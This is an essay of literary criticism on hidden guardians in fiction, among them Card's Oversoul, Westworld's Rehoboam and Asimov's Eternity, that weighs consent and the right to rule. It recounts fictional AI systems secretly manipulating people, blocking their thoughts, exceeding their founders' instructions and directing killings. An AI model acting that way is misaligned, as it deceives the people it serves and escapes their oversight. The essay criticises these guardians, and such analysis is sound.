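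The superior could have used Oconnor's rule against humanity. Its report described a species that had just invented nuclear weapons and had spent a century torturing its own members. Such a species might one day threaten every other mind in reach, and the superior had no proof that it wouldn't. People who act on that rule can't complain much when somebody else does, except that the evidence was a thousand years out of date and nobody gave them a hearing. Halman also seems to have waited until the monolith acted.

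No more than fifty people know about the plan, because the committee sees no point in spreading alarm. Poole wonders whether he should have kept the warning to himself, so that humanity could at least have had peace of mind. The fifty have become hidden guardians themselves, because they are deciding for the whole human race, for its own good and without its knowledge.

Their society is also used to open interference. Nearly everyone wears a Braincap, a device that connects the brain to computers and can detect dangerous mental illness while a technician adjusts it. Anyone who refuses to wear one is automatically suspect. Civil-rights groups protested at first, but people slowly and reluctantly came to see the monitoring as necessary. Their reaction falls somewhere between resignation and acceptance.

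### Judging one's own maker

The Culture ruined Chel but didn't create the Chelgrians, whereas humans owe the Firstborn the very minds with which they would judge them. A judge so indebted to a defendant would ordinarily hand the case to a colleague, but no human could take it, since all humans descend from those whose brains the monolith altered. The Jovians owed the Firstborn nothing, as far as anyone knows, but they are dead and can't judge them either.

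Humans can hardly argue that they would have been better off without the monolith, though the man-ape who died tapping stones together might have been. The man-apes were on their way to extinction, and Clarke says the odds were against their inventing tools on their own.

But the Firstborn would need more than this to justify destroying humanity. A surgeon who saves a baby's life doesn't gain the right to end it thirty years later. Farmers can weed because weeds can't object, but the Firstborn set out to grow creatures that could. The Firstborn also believe that nothing is more precious than mind, so by their own standard they would need a very strong reason to wipe out billions of minds, such as protecting even more. Humans could make this objection without relying on any values the monolith might have given them.

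When people approve of a guardian that shaped them, the guardian may have instilled that approval. Hostility is less suspect, since a guardian has little reason to encourage it. However, the monolith taught Moon-Watcher to be dissatisfied and to kill whatever he needed to kill. His first victim was a warthog that ignored him because man-apes had always been harmless. Three million years later, his descendants use much the same method against the monolith, which Halman says is incapable of suspicion. The monolith's teaching may explain why they thought of sabotage, but it doesn't make them wrong to use what they learned against it.

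Halman is an even harder case, because the monolith stores him and activates him when it needs him. When Poole asked whether he resented this, Halman answered, "Why should I resent it? I am performing my functions perfectly." Poole later told the committee that Halman might be a little resentful about being collected like a wildlife specimen. Halman helped to destroy the monolith, so his answer to Poole was poor evidence that he accepted its authority.

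Halman isn't sure that the sabotage was his own idea or Poole's. When Poole remarks how lucky it is that Halman was there when humanity needed him, Halman asks whether it was luck. He has twice glimpsed powers far superior to the monoliths, and perhaps to their makers, and he thinks that he and Poole may have less freedom than they imagine. Poole finds this chilling, tries to put it out of his mind, and takes the viruses out of his briefcase.

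## Alliance: Card's Oversoul and minds kept from thinking

Poole's committee sabotaged the monolith, an ancient machine that may have started to fail. In Orson Scott Card's Homecoming saga, five novels published between 1992 and 1995, a failing ancient machine also steers people in secret, but the characters who discover it try to get it repaired.

The Oversoul is the master computer of a planet called Harmony. People settled Harmony after their wars made Earth uninhabitable, and they wanted to stop their descendants from doing the same. They put up satellites that could watch people and influence their thoughts, and they altered human genes so that later generations would receive the signals. They designed the system to last twenty million years, and it has been running for forty million when the story starts.

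The Oversoul doesn't try to make people good, and they can still rob and murder each other. They have simple computers and energy weapons that recharge in the sun, but no fast transport or instant communication, which would let a quarrel between two cities spread across the planet. They don't even have wagons. The Oversoul seems to have kept wars small rather than prevented them. The publisher's synopsis of the first novel, *The Memory of Earth* (1992), claims that there is no war on Harmony, but Michael R. Collings notes in his review, *Penetrating the Heart of Mormonism*, that the city of Basilica stands between two rival, warlike nations.

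People on Harmony know that the Oversoul exists, but they think it is a god. In the opening pages, fourteen-year-old Nafai kneels beside his mat, slaps his bare thighs and chest, and offers the pain to the Oversoul. He doesn't know that it is a computer, or that it limits what he can think about.

The Oversoul keeps people from thinking about forbidden subjects by distracting them. Someone whose thoughts come close to one loses the thread or becomes stupid for a moment, then starts thinking about something else. The Oversoul can also block particular plans. In *The Ships of Earth* (1994), the third novel, Nafai's mother Rasa says that if any robbers think of coming near her party, the Oversoul "will make them forget the idea". Inventors might break a law against wagons or complain about it, but if they simply lose interest in wagons, they have nothing to complain about.

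### Why Nafai helps and Elemak doesn't

While studying, Nafai's older brother Issib, who can barely move without mechanical help, realises that there are things the Oversoul won't let people think about. He and Nafai start thinking about them on purpose. This is hard because people don't usually notice when their minds have wandered. They don't notice the blind spot in each eye either, but they can find it by closing one eye and moving a mark across a page until it disappears. Issib can check his thoughts against his studies, and the brothers can remind each other what they were talking about.

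They resent the interference and defy it. The Oversoul then begins to work with them because it needs help. It is losing memory and power, and men on Harmony have begun to think about conquest. It hopes to get advice and repairs on Earth from the Keeper of Earth, the mysterious entity its builders modelled it on. But nobody can go there without knowing about space travel, so it has to lift its ban for a few chosen people. According to the publisher's description on Open Library, this destabilises forty million years of social engineering.

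Nafai comes to accept the Oversoul's purpose partly because he can see what happens as its control weakens. His father, a rich trader, has had a vision of destruction and is the target of a murder plot by the faction around Gaballufix, his rival in Basilica. Nafai is in a better position than Susan Calvin, who only had to leave the Machines alone. The Oversoul needs his help, so it has some reason to tell him what the help is for.

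Elemak, the eldest brother, would lose more by helping. At twenty-four he leads trading caravans, and in the first chapter he comes home from a 128-day trip on which he probably shot a robber. Even people who dislike him think he is the family's natural leader. The Oversoul chooses Nafai instead, and Elemak never forgives Nafai for it. Card also makes Elemak violent and hungry for power, which makes it easy to overlook his valid complaint that he never agreed to go. Rasa thinks that he and some of the others are in the desert because of "stupid and vile decisions" they made. She may be right, but even if Elemak deserved to lose his home, that wouldn't mean he owed anything to the computer that wants him to leave the planet.

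Shedemei, a geneticist, makes much the same complaint but has none of Elemak's vices. She hates leaving her laboratory. When Rasa reminds her that the Oversoul sent her a dream about turning a desert into forest, she says she didn't ask for it, and Rasa answers, "Which of us did?" Shedemei stays because the camels carry seeds and embryos that nobody else knows how to revive. She behaves like an ally because she is looking after the cargo, not because she endorses the Oversoul.

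### The bans fail, and the alliance strains

In the later novels, the restrictions wear out, or the Oversoul waives them for its own party. In *The Call of Earth* (1993), a general called Moozh captures Basilica with an army that uses forbidden technology. WorldCat's entry for the novel describes him as challenging the Oversoul's bans. The novel's British publisher, Little, Brown, says he doesn't believe in the Oversoul but may be its unknowing instrument. If so, he is in the same position as Toran Darell, who hunted for the Second Foundation exactly as the Second Foundation had planned.

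Sixteen refugees from Basilica, including Nafai's family, reach Vusadka, where the founders left their starships. The Oversoul had kept people away for forty million years, but it lets this group in to rebuild one of the ships. Everybody else on Harmony stays under a system that is breaking down. *Earthborn* (1995), the last novel, takes place five centuries after the travellers settle on Earth, and the copy of the Oversoul that went with them is still looking for the Keeper.

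*Earthfall* (1995), the fourth novel, opens with the alliance in trouble because Nafai and his wife Luet both refuse the Oversoul's plan for the voyage. Everyone is supposed to sleep through it, but the Oversoul wants the couple to stay awake for ten years with a dozen of the older children and train them to run a colony. The other parents would find out when they woke up. Luet's sister Hushidh, for example, would wake to find her eight-year-old daughter eighteen and married. The Oversoul expects the colony to split and wants to prepare for it. Luet replies that the plan would cause the split, and that people would excuse a computer for not understanding how humans feel but wouldn't excuse her.

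Hushidh knows nothing about the plan, but she can see the ties between people as cords of light, and she notices that Luet's tie to her has almost gone. Luet has only been keeping a secret, but the secret is already separating her from everyone outside her household. Hushidh guesses that the Oversoul is behind it. She has sometimes been glad of its attention and sometimes resented it, and now she finds that suspicion alone is enough to end her loyalty. If the Oversoul is planning something terrible, she intends to stop it.

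Part of the plan still goes ahead, and during the voyage Nafai's side and Elemak's compete for the children's loyalty. Nafai and Luet have become hidden guardians themselves, like the fifty people who knew about the plan to infect the monolith.

### Whether the founders could agree on everyone's behalf

The founders knew what the Oversoul was for, but the more than a million generations who have lived under it since never agreed to it or even knew there was anything to agree to.

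John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that a father's promise can't bind his children. A man ruined by drinking can ask his friends to keep whisky away from him, but he can't ask them to keep it away from his great-grandchildren, who have never touched it, much less to make sure the children never think of the word. Locke also thought that people who go on living in a country silently consent to its government. But this is only plausible if they could leave, and on Harmony the Oversoul keeps people away from the starships.

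Most people live under laws that somebody else agreed to long ago. Nobody alive voted for the American constitution of 1787, but Americans can read, debate and amend it, so each generation has some chance to approve or change it. On Harmony, anyone who proposed an amendment would have to think about what it was meant to allow, and the Oversoul keeps people from thinking about it.

The founders could say that they were acting like parents who vaccinate a baby. The baby can't consent, and the parents don't need it to, because they are protecting its interests. The founders also had reason to think their descendants were in danger. In the novels, civilisation on Earth lasted for fewer than ten thousand years before the wars, while human beings on Harmony have survived over four thousand times as long. That record is impressive, but it would be just as impressive if the founders had never agreed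 to anything, so this argument doesn't depend on their consent. The comparison also overlooks the fact that parents are supposed to let go at some point.

The founders may have thought of that. They sealed the starships in a bubble without oxygen because, they said, their descendants might want them some day, so they didn't mean the restrictions to be absolute. But they left only the Oversoul to decide when that day had come, and it decided that it had come when it needed a ship for its own repairs.

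The founders' agreement gives some idea of what they authorised, which was a computer that would prevent large wars. According to the Kirkus review of *The Ships of Earth*, the Oversoul has also been breeding people who can communicate with it directly. Nothing suggests that the founders authorised this, or the secret education of other people's children. Someone who accepted the founders' right to speak for a million generations could still object that the Oversoul had exceeded its instructions.

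### Judging a guardian with an edited mind

Blocking a thought does less damage than some other kinds of interference. The Second Foundation changed people's feelings, removing the ones they would have needed to object. But if the Oversoul stops blocking a subject, Issib can think about it and judge it by what he already cares about.

But he would still find it hard to say whether the ban had been worthwhile. To know what people had lost because of it, he would have to think of everything wagons and telephones could have done over forty million years, such as taking grain to a starving town or calling a doctor. Someone who has only just learned from a guardian worried about war that wagons are possible will probably think of war wagons first. He can't easily estimate the benefit either, because he doesn't remember what happened on Earth. Those memories are in the Index, which belongs to the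 Oversoul, so his main source of evidence both for and against the ban is the Oversoul itself.

Nafai can't be sure where his values came from either. When Elemak mentions that he used his pulse, an energy weapon meant for hunting, against the robber, Nafai is shocked that anyone would use it on a person. His shock could come from conscience, upbringing, or forty million years of the Oversoul's influence, and like Darell, he can't tell which by introspection. In *Sacred Sci-Fi* (2011), an essay on Card's religion, Christopher C. Smith explains that the Oversoul's messages reach people as raw information, which their brains turn into words and images. He adds that Card suggests it can be hard to tell God's thoughts from one's own.

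Nafai and Luet's approval is suspect for the same reason as Kit Kinnison's calm, since the Oversoul bred and chose them for their ability to hear it. Elemak is a more independent witness, but he has his own reasons for wanting the Oversoul to be wrong.

Luet can at least think badly of the Oversoul. She calls it a "meddlesome, loathsome old bitch", and it doesn't make her forget what she was saying. Perhaps it respects her freedom to object, is too worn out to interfere, or thinks she will be more useful if it lets her shout. Her outburst shows only that it permits the objections she has thought of. It may have made her forget others before she could raise them.

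This makes it easier for her to condemn the Oversoul than to approve of it. One clear wrong is enough to condemn it, and the plan to take Hushidh's daughter for ten years is one. To approve of it with any confidence, she would have to know that nothing important was missing from her mind. The Oversoul can't settle this for her, because it has blocks in its own programming. Zdorab, a librarian who joined the party almost by accident, is better than anyone at finding ways round them.

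Christopher Smith is partly right that the Oversoul limits its interventions so as never to interfere with human freedom or moral responsibility. The people of Harmony still choose whether to steal, lie and kill, and are responsible for what they choose. But the robbers who forget their plan have lost a choice, and so has anyone who would have liked to invent the wagon. Card is more critical of guardianship in *The Worthing Saga*, where godlike guardians prevent pain and erase people's memories of death. Whereas the Oversoul tries to get itself repaired, these guardians stop intervening because, as Smith describes it, they conclude that their supervision has taken the meaning out of life.

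### The Book of Mormon and obedience

Card modelled the series on the Book of Mormon, the scripture that Joseph Smith, the founder of Mormonism, published in 1830. In the scripture's first book, God tells Lehi to take his family out of Jerusalem. Lehi's elder sons, Laman and Lemuel, rebel, and a younger one, Nephi, obeys. Nephi goes back to the city for a set of sacred records, finds their owner, Laban, lying drunk, and kills him because the Spirit tells him to. In Card's version, Nafai goes back to Basilica for the Index, finds Gaballufix drunk, and beheads him. Card followed the story so closely that some readers worried about plagiarism. He answered them in an open letter, which Eugene England's *Orson Scott Card* (1994) reviews along with the novels.

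This affects how readers judge the killing. Rasa defends her son by saying that "the Oversoul told him to", but according to Little, Brown's summary, the Oversoul caused him to do it. Nafai is responsible if he could have refused the order, but if the Oversoul caused the killing, he was its weapon rather than its ally. A Mormon reader has a reason to think Nephi was right, because God gave him the order. Nafai's order came from a computer that had a failing memory and needed the Index for its own plans. The Oversoul can make robbers forget a robbery, so it isn't obvious why it had to have a helpless drunk killed, except that Laban dies in the scripture.

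Collings likes the way Card looks beneath the religious narrative for human motives such as love, greed and fear. He thinks Card doesn't try to prove any theology because theological truth is never in doubt in Card's fiction. The novel works well as a study of a family, and the brothers react believably to their father's visions. But if the truth is never in doubt, Elemak is wrong from the start, because he is cast as Laman.

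Christopher Smith also admires much of the series, but he criticizes how it treats unbelievers. He finds the end of the last novel virulent because it implies that atheists know in their hearts that God exists and are too proud to admit it. If the same were true of everyone who refused the Oversoul, Elemak's refusal would be evidence only of his pride. A ruler who thought this way could count everybody as a supporter, including the people trying to overthrow him.

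A character in Card's *The Call of Earth* makes a gentler argument for choosing whichever of belief or unbelief makes life worth living, since the evidence favours neither. That argument might work for a god nobody can examine, but the Oversoul has a location, Vusadka, where Luet hears it more clearly than she ever did in Basilica. After listening to its plan for the children, she tells it, "And to think I once thought of you as...as a god."

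## Revolt: Westworld's Rehoboam and Asimov's The End of Eternity

Engerraund Serac, an immensely rich Frenchman in the third season of *Westworld* (2020), says that he and his brother came to America "to build a god". They built Rehoboam, a computer that secretly plans the life of almost everyone on Earth. When people find out about Rehoboam, they riot, and one of them orders it to erase itself, whereas Luet could do little more than swear at the Oversoul. In Asimov's *The End of Eternity* (1955), the rebel works for the guardian and undoes it so that it never existed.

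People can have three grounds for a revolt like this. Suppose a woman discovers that her brother has been secretly answering her job offers for years. She could complain that he harmed her by turning down good jobs and leaving her poor, or that he misjudged what was good for her by choosing high salaries when she wanted free evenings. Or she could admit that he chose better than she would have, and still object that it wasn't up to him. He can make amends for the harm, and he can correct his mistake by asking what she wants. But if he had no right to choose, he has to stop, even if he chooses well.

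### What Rehoboam does

Serac and his brother were boys playing on the outskirts of Paris when a nuclear bomb destroyed the city. They came to believe that humanity was heading for extinction, and that a machine that could predict people could prevent it. They turned for data to Liam Dempsey Sr., whose company, Incite, had records on the whole world. According to Collider, they won him over by showing him the stock market hours ahead, then moving it by buying and selling, and turning five million stolen dollars into a hundred million in a week. Rehoboam does much the same with people, forecasting what they will do and then pushing them.

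Rehoboam's file on Caleb Nichols, a former soldier who works in construction, predicts that he will kill himself within a decade. According to TV Tropes, it also rates him fit only for manual work, so every office he applies to turns him down. It advises against his marrying or having children. A man with no prospects and no family may well become suicidal, so the forecast helps to cause the death it predicts, and anyone who checked it afterwards would count it as accurate.

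Rehoboam cannot predict or control some people, whom Serac calls outliers. Serac is convinced that one of them will eventually destroy the world. Rehoboam sends some into dangerous work such as war, which Serac compares to a wood-chipper, and steers others into crime through an app called RICO. Serac locks up others, including his brother, and tries to edit them to make them predictable. In the episode "Passed Pawn", Caleb learns that he went through this treatment. The A.V. Club's *Secrets are revealed in an unrevealing way on Westworld* compares the treatment to an older adventure story in which the hero has a villain's brain rewired and everyone is expected to approve, but credits the episode with at least acknowledging the problem.

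The public knows about Incite, and Rehoboam stands in the company's lobby. Jonathan Nolan, who created the series with Lisa Joy, took the idea for this display from John Brunner's novel *Stand on Zanzibar* (1968), in which a corporation displays its computer in the same way. But people don't know that Rehoboam has a forecast for each of them, that it acts on the forecasts, or that it removes outliers. Even Dempsey, who paid for Rehoboam, took ten years to find the prisoners.

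Dempsey then threatened to go public. Serac said he had looked at every scenario in which this happened, and each ended in human extinction. Dempsey wasn't worried, because he had consulted the machine too and it had predicted that Serac wouldn't stop him. Serac explained that the forecasts have small gaps in which a person can act freely, and used one to beat Dempsey to death.

### Everyone gets their own file

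Dolores is a host, one of the lifelike robots from the amusement park of the earlier seasons. In the episode "Genre", she gets into Rehoboam with a key belonging to Dempsey's son, Liam. According to Culturess' *Westworld season 3 episode 5 review* (2020), Caleb insists that she send everyone their file, and she does. Passengers on a Los Angeles subway train look at their phones and read how they will die, which relationships won't last and which promotions they will never get. One man learns that his colleagues think he is "loud" and "flaky", as The Ringer's *Who Can Stop Dolores on 'Westworld'?* (2020) notes. By the time Dolores and Caleb reach the street, people are fighting and breaking windows.

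Each file contains assessments and projections of the person who receives it, but not Serac's argument for why anyone should steer people. A woman who throws a brick after reading the date of her death may be angry with Incite or her husband, or afraid of dying. The riots are therefore weak evidence of whether people would have accepted Rehoboam if they had heard the case for it.

Liam argues on the train that "there are some things people shouldn't know about themselves". Caleb later wonders whether Liam was right, and Dolores replies that Caleb had wanted to know and asks why everyone else shouldn't. Liam has a point about dates of death, since many people at risk of an incurable inherited disease choose not to be tested for it. But Dolores could have told people that the files existed and let them decide whether to look. Incite also didn't need to hide that a machine was deciding who got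 hired in order to preserve people's peace of mind.

Caleb also describes how soldiers overseas trapped and drowned rats in a bucket of water. The rats died quickly if they had no hope, but swam for hours if there was enough water to make escape seem possible. Collider reads the rats as a metaphor for people who keep working for a better life that Rehoboam has already ruled out. The secrecy itself causes this harm, because Caleb could have stopped applying for office jobs if Incite had told him that no office would ever hire him.

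It is harder to tell what Rehoboam had done for people. The Ringer says it "apparently" changed the world for the better. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction dismisses the season's Los Angeles as something out of a car advertisement. Viewers see very little ordinary life before the riots start, so they can't easily weigh what the rioters stood to lose.

### Caleb's decision

In the season's last episode, "Crisis Theory", Caleb makes his way through the riots to Incite's headquarters with a plan from Solomon, an earlier version of Rehoboam. Nolan and Joy based these scenes on the Hong Kong protests of 2019 and 2020. The Hong Kong protesters had five demands, but viewers learn little about what the rioters want in place of Rehoboam.

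Serac captures Caleb and shows him a forecast in which Solomon's plan ends humanity within decades. Maeve, another host, who has been working for Serac, then notices that Rehoboam is feeding Serac his words through an earpiece. Serac is the only person who takes instructions from the machine knowing what it is, which makes him its closest match to the willing subject Raz had in mind. Maeve turns on Serac and frees Caleb. Dolores has arranged for Caleb to control Rehoboam, and he tells it to erase itself.

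Since Rehoboam now obeyed him, Caleb could have ordered it to stop interfering with people and only warn them about wars. This would have been enough if his only objection was that Rehoboam had no right to rule, because an adviser doesn't rule anyone. He might have answered that another Serac would eventually take it over. But he made the decision for billions of people without consulting them, much as Trevize did.

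Dolores had also been acting as a hidden guardian to Caleb, the man who freed humanity from Rehoboam. She once saw him, as a soldier on a training exercise, stand up to a man who wanted to rape hosts, and she later manipulated events so that they would meet. She meant well, but she hid that she was steering him until near the end.

Westworld's creators seem to care about the right to rule. In an interview quoted by Winter Is Coming (2020), Nolan describes the moment when "the steering wheel starts kicking back in your hands" and says we have already reached it. A driver would find that alarming even if the car were steering him away from a tree. TV Tropes likewise describes Dolores's aim as letting people choose their own future.

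But Rehoboam's victims also have plenty of harm to complain about. Doux Reviews (2020) credits the elder Dempsey with understanding that nobody has the right to control everyone's fate. Yet he had made money from Rehoboam for ten years and changed his mind only after he found the prisoners. The reviewer soon discusses the prisoners too. The A.V. Club observes that the storytelling makes it fairly clear viewers shouldn't want Serac to win.

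Caleb comes closest to rejecting a guardian that might be right. If he believes Rehoboam's forecast that humanity will die out without its control, he chooses freedom even though he expects it to end in extinction. But he has good reason not to believe the forecast, because Rehoboam is about to lose its power and has already ruined his life.

### What happens after the erasure

The fourth season (2022) opens several years later, and Caleb is alive, married and a father. This is some evidence that Rehoboam had been bringing about the future it predicted for him. Then Charlotte Hale, a host who began as a copy of Dolores, uses flies to spread a parasite that lets her control people. Twenty-three years later, humans follow scripted routines for the hosts' entertainment. By the final episode, another host has made the humans kill each other, and Dolores expects them to die out.

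Rehoboam's forecast therefore looks roughly right about three decades later. Serac had unmasked Hale while Rehoboam was still running and failed to stop her, which weakens any claim that the machine would have prevented all this. He had also feared what people would do if left to themselves, whereas Hale conquers them by infecting them. Some people, also called outliers, can resist her signal, so humanity's best defence is the sort of person Serac wanted to remove.

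### *The End of Eternity*

The guardians in *The End of Eternity* call themselves Eternals. They live outside time, can enter almost any century from the twenty-seventh onwards, and make small changes that they calculate will reduce suffering. Andrew Harlan, a Technician who carries out these changes, once jammed a vehicle's clutch so that a student missed a lecture on mechanics. The student never became a solar engineer, an invention came ten years late, and a war in the following century no longer happened.

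Eternity also organises trade between centuries. But nobody living in those centuries can notice a Reality Change, because it replaces their memories along with everything else. They can't rebel against changes they don't know about, so any revolt has to come from inside Eternity.

Harlan falls in love with Noÿs Lambent, an aristocrat from the 482nd century, and hides her from a Change that would have altered her. He then discovers that his superiors are using him to train the man who must travel back and make Eternity possible. At the end, he takes Noÿs to 1932 and points a gun at her because he has worked out that she really comes from the far future. She admits it and explains that her people can see many possible futures. In every one that contains Eternity, humans put safety first and reach the stars too late, after other species have settled there. Humanity then loses heart and gradually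 dies out. Harlan could save Eternity by shooting Noÿs, but he lets her live, which prevents Eternity from ever starting.

Noÿs's main complaint is that the Eternals are wrong about what is good for humanity. Worlds Without End's *The End of Eternity* says that their paternalism protected people from destructive mistakes but stifled the urge to take risks. In an essay on Reactor, the novelist Jo Walton (2010) sees Cold War influence in the contrast between Eternity's planned centuries and a free, chaotic future in space. She takes Asimov to mean that the power to change history is a terrible idea however benevolent its holders are. Her reason is still the kind of changes they would make, although the claim sounds like an objection to anyone having such power.

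An Eternal could accept Noÿs's argument without giving up any of his principles. He already believes in working out what is best for humanity and arranging it, and she is telling him that he has miscalculated. If Eternity could have learned to allow spaceflight in time, her complaint would have disappeared, even though strangers would still have been rewriting people's lives.

Harlan also considers the harm Eternity does. He remembers how unhealthy relationships among the Eternals are and what happens to people when their home century ceases to exist. *The End of Eternity by Isaac Asimov* (Lehman, 2019) presents his choice as one between the safety of the established order and the risk of love. Harlan isn't well placed to judge Eternity, because he would have to shoot the woman he loves to preserve it.

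The revolt is also a Reality Change, much larger than jamming a clutch. It replaces the people of every century Eternity touched, without giving them a say. Noÿs's people planned it in secret, and she chose among several plans, picking one in which she and Harlan would be together. Harlan ends one hidden guardian on the instructions of another. If the new history leads to the Foundation stories, as *Foundation's Edge* hints, humanity escapes the Eternals but eventually comes under other hidden guardians, the Second Foundation and Daneel.

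### Guardians who leave when told

In "Into the Fire", a 1997 episode of the television series *Babylon 5*, two ancient races, the Vorlons and the Shadows, have been guiding younger ones for ages. The Vorlons believe in order and the Shadows in progress through conflict, and both are now destroying whole planets to win the argument. In Murray's synopsis, John Sheridan, who leads the younger races' fleet, tells the Vorlons that he doesn't like "being used... or lied to". He and his ally Delenn refuse to choose a side, while Lorien, an even older being, lets everyone see the exchange. A Vorlon objects that the two don't speak for the rest. Other ships then move into the path of missiles aimed at Sheridan's, which gives him a better claim to speak for others than Caleb or Harlan had. He orders both races out of the galaxy, and they leave once Lorien promises to go with them.

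J. Michael Straczynski, who created *Babylon 5*, compared the elder races to parents in a message reproduced in Barrett's *JMS on CompuServe* (1997). Sheridan similarly argues that the younger races were once too primitive to make their own decisions, then had help, and can now stand on their own. On this view, the guardians may have had a right to guide the younger races but lost it when those races grew up. Sheridan doesn't need to rely on this argument alone, because he can also complain about dead planets, and Delenn tells the guardians that they have forgotten what they originally wanted.

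### Whether anyone rebels against a good guardian

To test only whether a guardian has the right to rule, a story would need a guardian that harms nobody and is correct about what is good for people, and characters who know this and rebel anyway. None of these three works meets these conditions, and the committee that disabled Clarke's monolith was acting in self-defence. Such a story would be difficult to write because characters can't know that a guardian chose well unless they know how their lives would otherwise have gone, and usually only the guardian can tell them.

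But these characters can still say "even if you were right", as the woman could to her brother. We can also ask what would have satisfied them. Noÿs might have settled for an Eternity that built spaceships. Dolores wouldn't have accepted a Rehoboam that treated outliers kindly, if she meant what she said about choice. Sheridan had heard the Vorlons say they wished only the best for him, but he wanted them to leave.

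## Leaving or keeping the secret: The Truman Show, The Village and The City and the Stars

Sheridan had to order the Vorlons out of the galaxy because the younger races had nowhere else to live. When a guardian controls only a town, its people can leave instead. In *The Truman Show* (1998), M. Night Shyamalan's *The Village* (2004) and Clarke's *The City and the Stars* (1956), a guardian keeps people inside a small, enclosed place, and somebody gets out.

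It is easier to tell whether people approve of a guardian when it controls an enclave than when it controls the whole world. Susan Calvin couldn't compare her Earth with one that had no Machines, but anyone who leaves an enclave can see how other people live and decide whether to go back. If people know about the outside, can leave without much trouble and stay anyway, they probably approve of the guardian. But staying isn't good evidence of approval if the guardian has hidden the exit, made people afraid to leave or lied about what is outside.

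### How Truman works it out

Truman Burbank sells insurance in the island town of Seahaven. He doesn't know that the town is a studio set under a dome, that everyone he knows is an actor, or that 5,000 cameras have been broadcasting his life on television for thirty years. Christof, who created the programme, directs it from inside the artificial moon.

A lamp labelled "Sirius" falls out of the sky, and Truman soon hears on his car radio that an aircraft was shedding parts. *40 Beats (The Truman Show)*, a fan site's scene-by-scene account of the film, points out that the show explains each fault before Truman can think about it. When his radio picks up the crew describing his route to work, a presenter apologises for a stray police frequency. Truman finds a lift with no back wall and people eating lunch behind it. He also sees his father, who supposedly drowned years ago, alive and dressed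 as a homeless man, but strangers force the man onto a bus.

Any of these could be an accident, so Truman starts making predictions. Sitting in the car with his wife Meryl, he says they will see a lady on a red bike, a man with flowers and a Volkswagen with a dented fender. All three come past, because the extras are going round the block, but Meryl responds by mentioning a barbecue on Sunday.

Truman still doesn't know why anyone would do this. He tells his best friend, Marlon, that the whole world seems to revolve around him. Marlon replies that if everybody were in on it, he would have to be in on it too, and he isn't. The logic is sound, but it depends on Truman trusting Marlon, whose lines Christof is dictating through an earpiece.

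Years earlier, an actress called Sylvia had warned Truman that everyone was pretending. A man claiming to be her father said that she had schizophrenia, shouted that they were moving to Fiji and drove off with her. Truman had no way to check her story until the set began to fail.

### How Christof keeps him there

When Truman was a boy, he begged his father to sail further, and Christof had the actor playing the father pretend to drown in a storm. Truman, who lives on an island, has been terrified of water ever since. In Andrew Niccol's shooting script for *The Truman Show*, which differs from the finished film in places, two ferry workers bet on whether Truman will get aboard. The winner correctly predicts that he will pass through the turnstile but not board.

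Christof also uses gentler methods. A teacher in the script tells young Truman, who wants to be an explorer, that there is nothing left to explore. The travel agent has no seats to Fiji for a month, and a poster on her wall shows lightning striking a plane. When Truman takes a bus to Chicago instead, it breaks down.

Christof nevertheless insists that Truman is free. When Sylvia calls a live programme to accuse him of lying, he replies that Truman could leave at any time if he were absolutely determined to, and that he "prefers his cell" (*“The Truman Show” quotes*). Truman does eventually get out, but some prisoners also escape, and that doesn't show that the rest prefer prison. Christof also claims that he couldn't stop a determined Truman, but when Truman tries to leave by boat, Christof tries to sink it.

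Even if Truman preferred to stay, Christof created much of that preference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, autonomy at its simplest means governing oneself, guided by desires and considerations that aren't merely imposed from outside. Truman's fear of water clearly fails this test. His wish to travel comes much closer to passing, because everyone in Seahaven has spent thirty years trying to talk him out of it.

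Niccol's script also includes a plan to fake Truman's trip to Fiji. When Truman runs from a staged accident at a nuclear plant, the police tackle him just before he sees workers behind the trees building a Polynesian island with a fake volcano. Next to it is a mock airliner, with a sign for departures on one side and a sign welcoming passengers to Fiji on the other. If the workers had finished in time, Truman could have taken his trip, failed to find Sylvia and come home convinced that he had always been free to leave.

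### The last conversation

Truman leaves a dummy in his bed, escapes through a tunnel and sails away. Christof sends a storm after him. When a crew member objects that they can't let Truman die in front of a live audience, Christof answers that Truman was born in front of one. Truman ties himself to the boat, and Christof finally stops the storm. The boat then runs into the painted sky, where steps lead up to an exit.

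Christof then speaks to Truman for the first time. He says that the outside world is just as full of lies, but that Truman has nothing to fear in Seahaven. Part of this offer is attractive. The director, Peter Weir, shot the film in Seaside, Florida, which the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *The Truman Show* describes as a real managed community designed down to the last detail. Its residents chose to live there. But Christof promises safety a few minutes after nearly drowning Truman, and he deliberately gave Truman his greatest fear.

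At the end of The Truman Show, Truman asks Christof, the show's creator, if nothing was real. Christof says that Truman was, and that this made him good to watch. Truman gives his usual cheerful greeting, bows and walks out, without explaining why. He presumably wants to find Sylvia. He has also wanted to explore since he was a child, and he has just learned that his closest friend was reading from a script. He could leave for these reasons without thinking that life outside, which he has never seen, is better.

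When Truman stands at the open door, he knows roughly what Christof has done, and nobody is trying to stop him by force. This is the only free choice he gets about living in Seahaven. But his leaving doesn't prove that he would reject every guardian. If Meryl had loved him and Marlon had been his friend, he might have gone back and asked Christof to turn off the cameras.

### Whether Christof is a guardian

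Christof makes a great deal of money from Truman. The programme's income from product placement is as large as the gross national product of a small country, and Meryl interrupts an argument about her marriage to Truman to recommend a brand of cocoa. Christof may still care about Truman, just as a nurse may care about the patients she is paid to look after. He seems to believe that the outside world is sick and that he has given Truman a normal life. In Niccol's script, reuniting Truman with his father leaves Christof emotionally drained, although he says he won back the actor who plays the father partly with "a fat, new contract".

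Christof probably counts as a hidden guardian, since he believes he is doing good, but he would have done most of the same things if he had cared only about ratings. A corporation adopted Truman as an unwanted baby, but someone who only wanted to give him a safe home could have done so without broadcasting his life. The staged drowning caused the boy grief and guilt, and protected only the programme. Christof does stop the storm before it kills Truman, so there is a limit to what he will do for the show.

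In an essay in Philosophy Now, John McGuire argues that the real obstacles to making a programme like Truman's would be moral rather than technical. He asks how the public could tolerate such disregard for one man's privacy and autonomy. In the film, viewers are very fond of Truman. They cheer when he escapes, then look for something else to watch. Their approval doesn't mean that Christof's rule is accepted as legitimate, because he rules only Truman, the one person who doesn't know about the show.

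### The elders' monsters

In *The Village*, Edward Walker used to teach history. He met the other elders through counselling, and according to TV Tropes, someone close to each of them had been murdered. More than twenty years before the film's events, they moved into a wildlife reserve that Edward's family fortune pays for. They built a village there and began living as if it were the nineteenth century, and their children believe that it is.

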